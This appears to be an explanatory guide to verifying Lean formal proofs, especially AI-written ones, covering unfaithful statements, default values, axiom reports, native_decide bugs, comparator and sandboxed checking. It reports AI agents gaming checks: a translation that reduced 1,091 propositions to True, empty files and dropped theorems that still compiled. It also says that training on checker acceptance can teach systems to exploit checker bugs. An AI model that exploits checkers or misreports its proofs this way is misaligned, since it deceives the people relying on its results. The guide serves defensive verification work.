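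Claims about intentions are even harder to prove. Proving in Lean that a company's AI model does not intend to deceive anyone would first require a formal definition of intending to deceive, and there is no generally accepted one. A researcher could propose a definition based on the model's internal calculations and perhaps prove that a particular model never satisfies it, but we could draw conclusions about the model's intentions from that proof only if we already accepted the definition. A narrower claim, such as that the program running the model never opens a network connection, can have a certificate because it is a claim about software.

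| Kind of claim | What certificate to ask for | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| A number is composite, or a conjecture has a simple counterexample | The factors or the counterexample, with a way to check them | Whether the check tests the right property |
| A theorem with a long or AI-written proof | A complete formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what the theorem means |
| A theorem that relies on published results | A formal proof that states those results as hypotheses | Whether each hypothesis is true as written |
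| A theorem that relies on a large computation | A formal proof of the computation and of the argument that it is enough | The formal statement, and the argument too if only the computation has a proof |
| A program does what it should | A formal proof that it meets a written specification | Whether the specification is adequate, and whether the unverified parts work |
| A physical system will behave in a certain way | A formal proof that the behaviour follows from a stated model | Whether the model fits the system, by measurement |
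| An AI model has certain intentions | None, unless people first accept a formal definition | The definition, and evidence from the model's behaviour |

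## Checking that the right theorem has been proved

Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement matches its name, its comments or what the author meant. It would accept a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 as a theorem named `riemann_hypothesis`, so anyone who receives a formal proof has to read the statement. Miranda thinks a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but he adds that checking a statement's translation into formal language takes far less effort than checking a proof.

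### What to read and what to skip

Most of a long formal proof doesn't matter for this purpose. A definition that appears only inside the proof can be strange or badly named without affecting what the theorem establishes. The reader needs the final statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. It helps to go through them in this order:

1. Find the final theorem and print its full statement with Lean's `#check` command. The text in the file may not show everything, because an author can declare a hypothesis once and have Lean add it to theorems hundreds of lines later.
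2. List the definitions that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Include notation, since an author can give symbols such as `+` and `^` new meanings.
3. Separate Mathlib's definitions from the new ones, and make sure that the copy of Mathlib is an official version. Many people have read and used Mathlib's definitions, so mistakes in them are much less likely.
4. Read each new definition, write down in ordinary words what it requires, and compare this with a textbook or the original paper.
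5. Test the new definitions on simple cases. A definition of a prime number should accept 7 and reject 1 and 9, and Lean can prove all three.
6. Find an example that satisfies all the theorem's hypotheses at once.

A program can list the definitions, but someone who knows the subject has to compare them with the mathematics. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports early experiments in which a single unfaithful definition, buried deep in the code, undermined every theorem the AI agents were supposed to prove. Its remedy is for the system to lock a set of approved statements before the agents start.

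When the theorem comes from a paper, the reader can also compare the formal statement with the original line by line. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which concerns a result in quantum computing theory, includes instructions for such an audit. The auditor checks for extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") and weakened conclusions. The auditor also searches the code for words such as "Bridge", "Residual" and "Assumptions", which can mark an unfinished part of the argument. An extra hypothesis doesn't count as a fault if a faithful formal version seems to need it.

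### Hypotheses that contradict each other

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author wants to prove it only for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but types 1 instead of 2 in the last hypothesis:

```
theorem goldbach_case (n : ℕ) (h1 : n > 2) (h2 : n % 2 = 0) (h3 : n % 4 = 1) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
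  exfalso
  omega
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder, so `h2` requires n to be even and `h3` requires it to be odd. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, derives `False` from these contradictory hypotheses. Lean accepts the theorem, and its list of axioms looks normal, but the theorem applies to no numbers.

Trying to satisfy the hypotheses would expose the mistake immediately. With the typing error corrected, the number 6 works:

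```
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ n % 2 = 0 ∧ n % 4 = 2 := ⟨6, by decide⟩
```

The number 6 satisfies all the hypotheses, so they can hold together. They may still exclude cases the author intended, so it helps to try a few typical cases too. In research mathematics, where even one example may be difficult to find, the reader can instead ask an AI system to derive `False` from the hypotheses. If it succeeds, Lean can confirm the derivation, and the theorem is worthless. If it fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory.

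Hypotheses can also contain most of what a reader expects the proof to establish. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, and each of its implications has a Lean proof that uses only the three standard axioms. But its Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations enter only through hypotheses, some of which are facts accepted from the literature. The paper states this, but someone who saw only the title and the list of axioms could easily think the Lean theorems were about the equations themselves.

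### Division by zero and other default values

Suppose a car travels 100 kilometres in t hours. The following theorem states that the journey can take less than an hour at an average speed below 1 kilometre per hour:

```
theorem slow_and_quick : ∃ t : ℚ, 0 ≤ t ∧ t < 1 ∧ 100 / t < 1 :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

This is absurd, but Lean accepts it. The proof uses t = 0, and Lean defines 100 / 0 as 0, which is less than 1. With `0 < t` instead of `0 ≤ t`, the statement would have been false and impossible to prove.

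Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. By returning 0, division spares users from supplying a proof that the denominator isn't zero each time they write a fraction. The convention does not make Lean inconsistent, because theorems that need a nonzero denominator, such as x / x = 1, include that condition. Lean and Mathlib have many conventions like this:

| Expression | In ordinary mathematics | In Lean and Mathlib |
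|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| 2 − 5, for natural numbers | Not a natural number | 0 |
| The least member of an empty set of natural numbers | Does not exist | 0 |
| The sum of a divergent series of real numbers | Undefined or infinite | 0 |
| The derivative of a function where it has none | Undefined | 0 |

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI agents running into these conventions while formalizing results on two Erdős problems. Several of their statements involved sums or limits whose true value was infinite, and Lean silently set them to 0, which hid a missing condition. To fix this, the agents had to rewrite the definitions using a number system that includes infinity.

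*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a neater example. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. If an author defines n in Lean as the least member of the set of such numbers, which is empty, Lean makes it 0. Lean then accepts algebra involving 1/(n + 1), although the number in the original text doesn't exist.

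A default value can also make a reasonable claim false, which is much less dangerous. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives the example of estimating an unknown θ from a measurement y = φθ as y/φ. When φ is 0, Lean evaluates y/φ to 0 whatever θ is, so the claim that the estimate equals θ fails. The author therefore has to add the condition that φ is not zero, which the original argument needed anyway.

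### Fermat's short statement

Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The theorem's statement uses only natural numbers, comparison, addition and powers, with no new definitions. The reader has to confirm that the symbols have their usual meanings and that the hypotheses are the right ones, which takes a few minutes.

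The statement is also hard to get wrong without anyone noticing. Without `hn`, 3² + 4² = 5² would be a counterexample, and without `ha`, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be one. Either omission would make the statement false, so Lean could accept a proof only if its rules were inconsistent or its kernel had a bug. The remaining danger is an extra condition, such as n < 3, that would leave no cases to prove, but a reader can see at once that there isn't one.

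### Navier–Stokes and the Clay Institute's wording

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid's smooth motion can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements (A) and (B) are that smooth solutions always exist, in infinite space and in a repeating box respectively. Statements (C) and (D) are that smooth solutions can fail to exist in those same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove (C) and (D), using a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force.

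Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* formalizes all four statements in Lean. In that version, (C) needs the equation itself and a list of conditions on the initial velocity, the force and the solution. The initial velocity and force have to be smooth, meaning that all their derivatives exist, and both must shrink faster than any power of distance. The initial velocity must also be divergence-free, so that the fluid is not expanding or compressing anywhere. Without these conditions, (C) would have an easy proof:

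| Condition | What an author could use without it |
|---|---|
| The initial velocity is smooth | A jagged initial velocity, which no smooth solution can match at time 0 |
| The initial velocity is divergence-free | A fluid that starts by expanding, when every solution must be incompressible |
| The initial velocity shrinks with distance | The same velocity everywhere in space, which has infinite energy from the start |
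| The force is smooth and shrinks with distance and time | A force that becomes infinite and breaks the flow directly |

Conditions on the solution have the opposite effect. (C) asserts that no solution exists, so an extra condition on what counts as a solution makes (C) easier to prove, and an impossible condition makes it trivial. For (A), which asserts that solutions exist, the danger is leaving a condition out. A reader therefore has to know which statement is being proved to judge whether a discrepancy matters. Proving that a motionless fluid with no force on it counts as a solution is a useful test, because it rules out a definition that nothing can satisfy.

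Default values also need checking. Google DeepMind's file calculates divergence from derivatives, and notes that it is 0 wherever the velocity isn't differentiable. A jagged velocity field could then pass as incompressible, but the file rules this out by separately requiring smoothness. The file also follows a correction appended to the Clay Institute's description. The correction requires the pressure, as well as the velocity, to repeat in the repeating box. Someone working from the uncorrected text would have formalized a slightly different problem.

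OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code release for the proof, describes the formal theorems in terms that match (C) and (D), for every positive viscosity. It also includes instructions for comparator, a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted reference statement. But (C) allows an outside force, and Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people take the Navier–Stokes problem to mean the versions without one. The Clay Institute nevertheless said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". At the end of that month, checking that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim was still part of the unfinished review.

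An earlier attempt shows how easy it is to get this kind of statement wrong. Joseph (2025) announced formal versions of the prize problems in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, a March 2025 thread on the Lean chat forum, and asked for corrections. Within two hours, Kim Morrison noticed that the Navier–Stokes statement covered only one initial condition at a time. The correct statement is that either a smooth solution exists for every initial condition, or there is an initial condition for which none exists.

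Mario Carneiro then pointed out that even this version seemed trivial. Either every initial condition has a smooth solution or some initial condition doesn't, so the whole statement follows in one step from the law that every proposition is true or false. Winning the prize requires proving a particular alternative, and Google DeepMind's file avoids the problem by stating the four alternatives separately.

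Other definitions in the project had misleading names. A "linear operator" could be any function, linear or not. A geometric object had a field named `is_smooth` that held a proposition but not a proof of it, so an author could fill it with a false statement such as 1 + 1 = 3. Joseph had warned that he wasn't a mathematician, and the next day he thanked his critics and promised several changes.

### Whether the formal proof follows the paper

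In October 2026, Bastounis and colleagues argued that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, so Lean's acceptance provides no evidence for the written argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their objection is separate from the question of whether the formal statement is the intended theorem.

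In their first example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof used an incorrect factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the theorem, even though the supplied proof was wrong.

OpenAI's manuscript works through two discrepancies. The first concerns an equation of the form Nφ = F, where N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction. The manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

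The manuscript's argument splits F into waves with frequencies k. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives make the wave at frequency k shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ adds m powers of |k|, and undoing N adds at most one more, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate with an exponent of 4, so it needs one more derivative.

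This arithmetic supports the manuscript's sharper bound, so the discrepancy isn't evidence of a mistake. It doesn't affect the main theorem either, because F is smooth and has as many bounded derivatives as needed. But Lean has not checked the m + 4 bound.

The second discrepancy is larger. The manuscript uses a published theorem to bound a quantity involving pressure by the size of the difference between two possible flows. The Lean proof argues differently, without that theorem, and its bound also depends on how rapidly the difference varies in space. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the manuscript's holds at almost every time.

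They found both discrepancies after GPT-6 Astra, asked to look for mistranslations, had reported them in about three minutes. They then checked the details by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would explain the differences, but it would also mean that the Lean proof does not certify the manuscript.

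Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. Phrases such as "the smallest n with this property" make sense only if such an n exists, and no program can decide this for every equation. This does not prevent the reader of a single theorem from asking for a proof that n exists.

### How often AI-written statements are wrong

Nobody has a reliable overall figure for how many of the formalizations that compile are unfaithful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) calls this an open question and says that answering it would take a systematic blind audit. The system it describes failed in five successive ways, and each new failure got past the safeguard against the previous one. At first it produced an empty file, which compiles without errors. Later it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and eventually it wrote a theorem with half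 of the statement missing.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes AI agents translating CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. The first audit of the whole project found that the translation had reduced 1,091 propositions to `True`, which can be proved in one step. The command that seemed to compile the whole project had compiled only one file, because that file didn't import any of the others. The team restored the propositions before relying on later checks. The team's final list had 4,908 targets, though these may not be the same kind of item as the 1,091 propositions.

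Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote responses from the Lean forum. Jack McCarthy examined one book, for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had formal versions, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results Meta had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are informal reports on two of the 26 books by people who were plainly annoyed, so they don't establish how common such problems are across the whole library.

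*M2F* (2026) reports a better result in one of its evaluations, where people compared every textbook theorem used as a proof target with the source and had to change none. However, its early runs have no separate record of each check.

A wrong statement may also come from the source. In *LeanMarathon*, a reviewing agent recorded 32 problem areas in the formalization. In 26, the formal version departed from a sound proof, but in the other six the original paper's argument was incomplete. Mejari and colleagues found a similar gap in a standard textbook on estimating models from data. A lemma that seems to hold for every sequence of random noise holds only with probability 1, and some exceptional sequences violate it. They had to change the lemma to prove it in Lean.

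Collections of unsolved problems are particularly vulnerable to misstatements. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,615 formal statements, of which 1,029 are open conjectures. An author who can't formalize the known proof of a theorem has reason to suspect the formal statement. An open conjecture has no known proof to check against, so a mistake in its statement may surface only when an AI system proves it suspiciously easily. On the *Formal Conjectures* project page, Google DeepMind therefore welcomes very short proofs and counterexamples that test the definitions.

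### How well people and models find the mistakes

AI systems can repeatedly miss errors in their own statements. *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalization of results in statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can fail when the curve rises and falls. The agents couldn't prove these statements, so they kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing bigger changes to the proof. A person eventually found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

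*AI4SLT* recommends rereading the statement when a `sorry` persists. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), when several AI agents report that a statement is false, the system tries to prove its negation, which would confirm that the statement is false. Neither method catches a statement that is true but weaker than intended, because it can be proved without difficulty.

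Meta's project also checked for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, but these checks did not prevent the errors that the forum found. *M2F* uses AI reviewers to decide what to look at first, but people decide what to accept, because the AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the translating model.

People disagree about faithfulness too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) re-examined 54 formal statements that compiled but failed its review. Lean proved four of them equivalent to statements that human reviewers had accepted for the same problems. In each case, at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong, unless faithfulness requires more than logical equivalence.

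In another case, the original problem was false as written because it failed for an empty set. The human reviewers had accepted a literal translation, which was also false. The rejected version was true because it added the condition that the set is not empty. Which translation is faithful depends on whether it should match what the author wrote or what the author meant.

For an important theorem, two people can write the formal statement independently and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. This catches any mistake that only one of them made. The proof of equivalence must not use the theorem itself, because in Lean any two true statements imply each other. Once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, it is easy to prove it equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. *SemantEq* (2026) describes a tool that accepts a proof of equivalence only if every part of it, including each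 branch of a case split, actually uses one statement to derive the other.

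## Running the checks on a proof someone else supplies

Even when the formal statement is right, the reader has to confirm that the supplied files contain a proof of it. A build without errors is good evidence if the author is honest and careful, but a Lean file is also a program, and its code can add a theorem that the kernel never checked or change other files on the computer that builds it.

Lean's reference manual recommends a series of increasingly strict checks, depending on whether the proof is honest or malicious. An honest proof may contain mistakes, including bugs in the author's tactics. A malicious one is designed to mislead the user or exploit a fault, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. This doesn't mean that AI systems usually try to deceive people, but nobody knows what is in millions of unread lines, so the reader should treat them as if they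 could be malicious.

The full procedure has nine steps:

| Step | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the machine | Code that damages your files or tampers with your other work |
| 2. Fix the Lean and Mathlib versions | Altered libraries and known kernel bugs |
| 3. Build from source | Compiled files that don't match the source |
| 4. Confirm that there is no `sorry` | Missing proofs |
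| 5. List the axioms | Unstated assumptions |
| 6. Run comparator against a reference file | A proof of a different theorem |
| 7. Replay the exported proof through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| 8. Run an independent checker | A bug in only one checker |
| 9. Publish versions, logs and patches | Results that nobody else can repeat |

### Isolating and building the project

Building a Lean project runs its metaprograms with the user's own permissions. A malicious one could delete documents, steal passwords, or alter the Lean installation so that every later check reports success, even if the proof is wrong. It is therefore safer to build the project on a virtual machine or spare computer that holds nothing private and can be erased afterwards. It is also sensible to disconnect that machine from the internet once it has downloaded Lean and the libraries.

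A project normally specifies the version of Lean and the exact revision of Mathlib it needs. The reader should get both from their official sources and check whether that version of Lean has known faults. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a kernel bug that allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report, but a project that specifies an older version of Lean will still use the faulty kernel.

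Long proofs often fail to build under a newer version of Lean because tactics and library names change. In that case, the reader can build the proof with the original version, export the proof terms, and check those with an up-to-date kernel that can read them.

Building from source means discarding any compiled files that came with the project. Lean loads compiled files (`.olean`) without validating their format, so an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it. Mathlib's official cache of compiled files is a reasonable exception for readers who trust it, according to *Comparator*, the documentation for Lean's comparator tool.

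### Reading the axiom report

Searching the text for `sorry` is quick but unreliable, because it finds harmless uses in comments and can miss a `sorry` that is in an imported library or inserted by a metaprogram. The two blue ticks that Lean's editor shows beside a theorem can also mislead. They mean that the kernel has accepted the theorem's proof, but they appear even if the proof uses a lemma that depends on `sorry`.

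A better check is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For an ordinary proof of a theorem called `fermat`, the report looks like this:

```
'fermat' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three standard axioms. Some proofs need only one or two of them, or none. Anything else in the list needs an explanation:

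| Entry in the report | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `sorryAx` | Part of the proof is missing | Treat the theorem as unproved |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` or `Lean.ofReduceBool` | The proof relies on compiled programs | Find out what they compute and why |
| A name containing `_native.native_decide` | The proof relies on one particular compiled computation | Read what the axiom asserts |
| Any other name | Someone declared an extra axiom | Read it and decide whether it is true |

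The report covers only the theorem the reader asks about, so a `sorry` elsewhere in the project doesn't matter unless that theorem depends on it.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) publishes a report that lists four extra axioms. Hellwig's theorem states that every extension of one finite field by another contains an element with two useful properties. Two of the axioms are published results that he assumed instead of formalizing. One of these, from an earlier paper, covers every case in which the degree of the extension, n, is at most the size of the smaller field, q. The Lean proof therefore establishes the conjecture only for n greater than q.

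The other two axioms let compiled programs do the large computations. AI systems wrote all the Lean code. Hellwig built it on his own computer, compared the two assumed results with their sources, and read the formal statements and their definitions. He did not review the rest of the Lean code, which is reasonable because the kernel checks those proofs.

In a forum discussion of AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) said that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. This is a useful warning, but the actual effect depends on the axiom. A well-known theorem, copied correctly, adds little to what the reader must accept, while an axiom that contains the hard part of the argument may leave almost nothing proved.

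Readers should print an axiom's statement as well as its name, because the name doesn't show whether the axiom is harmless. The documentation for Axiom's *verify_proof*, a proof-checking tool, warns that an attacker could give a malicious axiom a name that matches the usual pattern for compiled computations.

The axiom report from `#print axioms` could also be wrong. Rute (2025) argued that a dedicated checking tool should not rely on this command, because it is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs. Code in the project might also change what the command displays. A clean report is enough for an honest author's proof, but an unreviewed AI-written proof needs a second list of axioms produced outside the project.

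### When a proof relies on compiled code

Lean's `decide` tactic can prove a statement by having the kernel carry out a calculation. The `native_decide` tactic instead runs compiled code outside the kernel and adds an axiom asserting the answer. The reader then has to trust Lean's compiler and its supporting code, which together are far larger than the kernel.

The compiled program may also differ from the definition that the kernel uses. Programmers can attach a faster replacement to a Lean function, and the kernel does not check that the two always agree. If they disagree on one input, the kernel can accept a proof of one answer while `native_decide` adds an axiom asserting the other. Any statement can then be proved from the contradiction.

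In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed how this could happen. While testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6, the security company found a fault in a function that extracts part of a text string. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition correctly gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Together, these results gave a "proof" that a non-empty string was empty, from which Fermat's Last Theorem followed.

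Lean 4.33.1 displayed its blue ticks beside this theorem, but the axiom report listed a fourth axiom after the three standard ones, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The name shows that the proof relies on a compiled computation. This should make a reader suspicious, because Fermat's Last Theorem covers infinitely many cases and the proof gives no argument that reduces them to a finite calculation. The kernel was right to accept the proof, since the theorem does follow from the false axiom. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

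A legitimate proof can depend on many more axioms of this kind. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain sum of eleven fractions is never negative when the variables are positive. The proof reduces the problem to exact calculations with large polynomials, including about 40,000 comparisons of coefficients. Its axiom report lists only the three standard axioms and 1,215 axioms for compiled computations, with no `sorry`.

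Guo and colleagues disclose these axioms and explain the computations behind them. They also supply two Python programs that together repeat the exact arithmetic in less than ten seconds. A fault in Lean's compiler would be unlikely to affect the Python programs in the same way, so their agreement with Lean is good evidence that the calculations are right. The programs don't check the argument from the calculations to the inequality, but that argument is an ordinary Lean proof, which the kernel has checked.

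The project uses Lean 4.29.0, one of the versions with the string fault. The fault probably makes no difference, because the calculations involve integers and polynomials. Building the project with a corrected version would remove the doubt.

The number of such axioms is a poor measure of the risk. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each compiled computation, while earlier versions used the same general axioms for all of them. Hellwig's project uses the older method, so its 25 checking programs add only two axiom names to the report. In both projects, the reader has to trust the same compiler.

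The newer method does have the advantage that independent checkers, which can't run Lean's compiled computations, can still check the rest of the proof if each computed result appears as its own axiom. Someone who doesn't want to trust the compiler at all would have to ask for a version in which the kernel does the calculations.

### Comparing the proof with a reference file

Reading the statement in the submitted files is not always enough, because those files could change what a symbol means or how Lean displays a statement. To guard against this, the reader can write the statement in a separate file, or get one from someone they trust, and run comparator. The reference file has `sorry` where the proof would go:

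```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The supplier's file has to contain the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change, and exports the results as data. Outside the sandbox, it then checks three things:

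- The two statements are the same, including every definition they use.
- The proof uses only axioms on the reader's list.
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

A short configuration file tells comparator what to check:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["fermat"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
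}
```

"Challenge" is the reference file and "Solution" is the submitted one. The last line adds a second checker, nanoda. With these settings, comparator would reject the Trail of Bits proof because its fourth axiom is not on the list. The log will contain an expected warning about the `sorry` in the reference file. In a sample log from Axiom, a successful run ends with the message "Your solution is okay!"

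These guarantees hold only under certain conditions. The most important is that the reader has not already built the submitted project on the same machine, since its code could have changed the reference file. Anyone who has done steps 3 to 5 should therefore run comparator on a fresh machine. The reader must also control the build settings and everything the reference file imports, and must not run comparator from an administrator's account. The sandbox prevents most file changes but lets the submitted code read the whole file system, so private data should not be on the machine.

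Some problems also require the solver to supply an answer, and comparator can't check whether it is the kind of answer intended. For example, a reference file might require a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, where the intended answer is either `True` or `False`. The solver could instead supply the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so a person has to read the answer.

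An earlier tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submitted proof with a reference file, checks its axioms and replays it through the kernel. In September 2025, Rute thought it was ahead of any official Lean tool. But it checked one file at a time without checking that file's imports, so it could have missed a bad proof in another file of a large project. Rute suggested running another tool, lean4checker, on the whole project first. Comparator also replays the submitted theorem's dependencies. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written formal proofs uses Comparator to check submissions automatically.

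If no reference file is available, *LeanParanoia* can scan a project for known tricks. According to its description, it cannot guarantee soundness, and critical proofs should be compared with a reference file.

### Replaying the proof and using a second checker

During an ordinary build, a metaprogram can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Replaying the proof catches this by sending the finished proof terms through the kernel, without running the tactics that built them.

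The command `lean4checker --fresh` does this with the compiled files. It also catches some accidental faults, such as a bug in how Lean handles several proofs at once. But it does not check the format of the compiled files, and the reader has to build the project first, which could run malicious code. Hanson (2026) considers lean4checker useful only against basic tampering, and comparator "a lot more airtight".

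Comparator replays the exported proof instead of loading compiled files outside its sandbox. A single run therefore includes steps 6 and 7, as well as step 8 if the reader turns on nanoda.

Nanoda is a separately developed checker written in Rust, while Lean's kernel is written in C++. If both accept a proof of a false theorem, either they share a fault or the proof exploits a different fault in each. For an important result, the reader can also run Carneiro's lean4lean or other checkers from Lean's Kernel Arena, a public collection. Disagreement between independent kernels can expose bugs that neither would reveal alone (Lean, 2026).

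A proof that one checker rejects may still be correct. The checker may have run out of memory or may not support a feature the proof uses. The reader should find out which theorem failed and why before drawing a conclusion.

Independent checkers can also produce their own reports of the axioms a proof uses. Bailey and Rute (2026) discuss a nanoda option that prints these axioms after checking the proof. Some checkers can display a theorem's statement without the source file's notation, which helps when an author may have changed what a symbol means. Because *nanoda lib* can read an exported proof as a stream, someone checking a very long proof doesn't have to save the whole export first.

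### Publishing the result

Other people should be able to repeat the check without asking the person who ran it. They need the versions of Lean, Mathlib and every checker, the reference file, the commands, the axiom report and the complete logs. They also need the project's commit identifier, a code that identifies the exact version of the files checked.

The record should also include any changes a reader has to make, such as correcting a line that no longer works in a newer version of Lean or raising a checker's memory limit. Publishing these changes as a patch lets others see whether they affect the theorem, and makes clear that the check succeeded on the modified files.

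Guo and colleagues provide most of this information, including the commit, checksums for their data, and a command that prints the axioms. They also say that they inspected the axioms using existing compiled files and had not done a clean build of the repository they published. Their records show an earlier successful build, but the published copy could lack a file or contain a different version of one, so a reader should begin with a clean build.

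### Matching the checks to the supplier

How many of the nine steps a proof needs depends on who or what produced it and how much others will rely on it.

| Supplier | Likely problems | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| An honest author who may make mistakes | A `sorry` in a lemma, a forgotten axiom or a faulty tactic | A build, an axiom report and lean4checker |
| An AI system trained to get proofs accepted | The same mistakes, or a fault in the checker that training taught it to exploit | All nine steps, with at least one independent checker |
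| A deliberate attacker | Any of these, or an attack on the reader's computer, the sandbox or the libraries | All nine steps on separate machines, with several independent checkers |

lean4checker is worth running on an honest author's proof because it takes little extra work and can catch accidental faults. The author must still have stated the theorem correctly.

Proofs from AI systems call for more caution, even if nobody wants the systems to cheat. When developers train a system by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof, a proof that exploits a bug in the checker earns the same reward as a correct one. Training can therefore teach the system to exploit bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that agents will do this if their training depends on formal tools that are not robust.

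In December 2025, Rute said that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks. But in 2026, people using AI systems produced both the false Collatz disproof and the Trail of Bits example. Both cases suggest that AI can help find faults that ordinary use had not revealed, though neither involved an AI system secretly cheating its users.

An earlier edition of Lean's guidance listed proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as the high-risk cases that need comparator. At that time, comparator used only the official kernel. The newer edition adds "unaligned AI" to the high-risk cases and recommends external checkers.

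The manual classes AI-written proofs as malicious if nobody has reviewed them, but suggests reserving comparator for high-risk cases, so its advice on ordinary AI-written proofs is not entirely clear. Someone exploring an idea could reasonably stop after an axiom report and lean4checker. But if other people will rely on the theorem, writing a reference file and running comparator takes little effort compared with the harm a false result could do.

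An attacker can also target the checking process, for example by supplying a library with a familiar name but altered definitions, or by escaping the sandbox. The sandbox program that comparator uses has a known vulnerability, which Lean's recommended command guards against until a Linux update fixes it. A cautious reader can build the project on a disposable machine and copy the compiled files to a clean one, where comparator can check them without rebuilding the project. The compiled files still need careful handling because they could be malicious.

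### Buzzard and the 1.2 million lines

Kevin Buzzard has dealt with AI-written proofs from several sources and describes some in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof relied on a theorem from the 1960s whose proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of class field theory, an advanced branch of number theory.

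Less than a week after Buzzard asked whether the counterexample had a formal proof, the company Logical Intelligence told him that its AI system had formalized the paper. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code and found it proved that the counterexample worked if the theorem from the 1960s was true. This was a valuable result, but the hardest background mathematics was still an assumption.

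On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided an AI model to a complete formal proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. The model, Sol, had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. A year earlier, Buzzard had thought it a fantasy to formalize global class field theory, which the proof needed. Alexeev made the code public, and Buzzard ran it in a sandbox on his own machine because, as he wrote, "one cannot trust AI-generated code". He also looked at what the code was proving and found difficult theorems about number fields.

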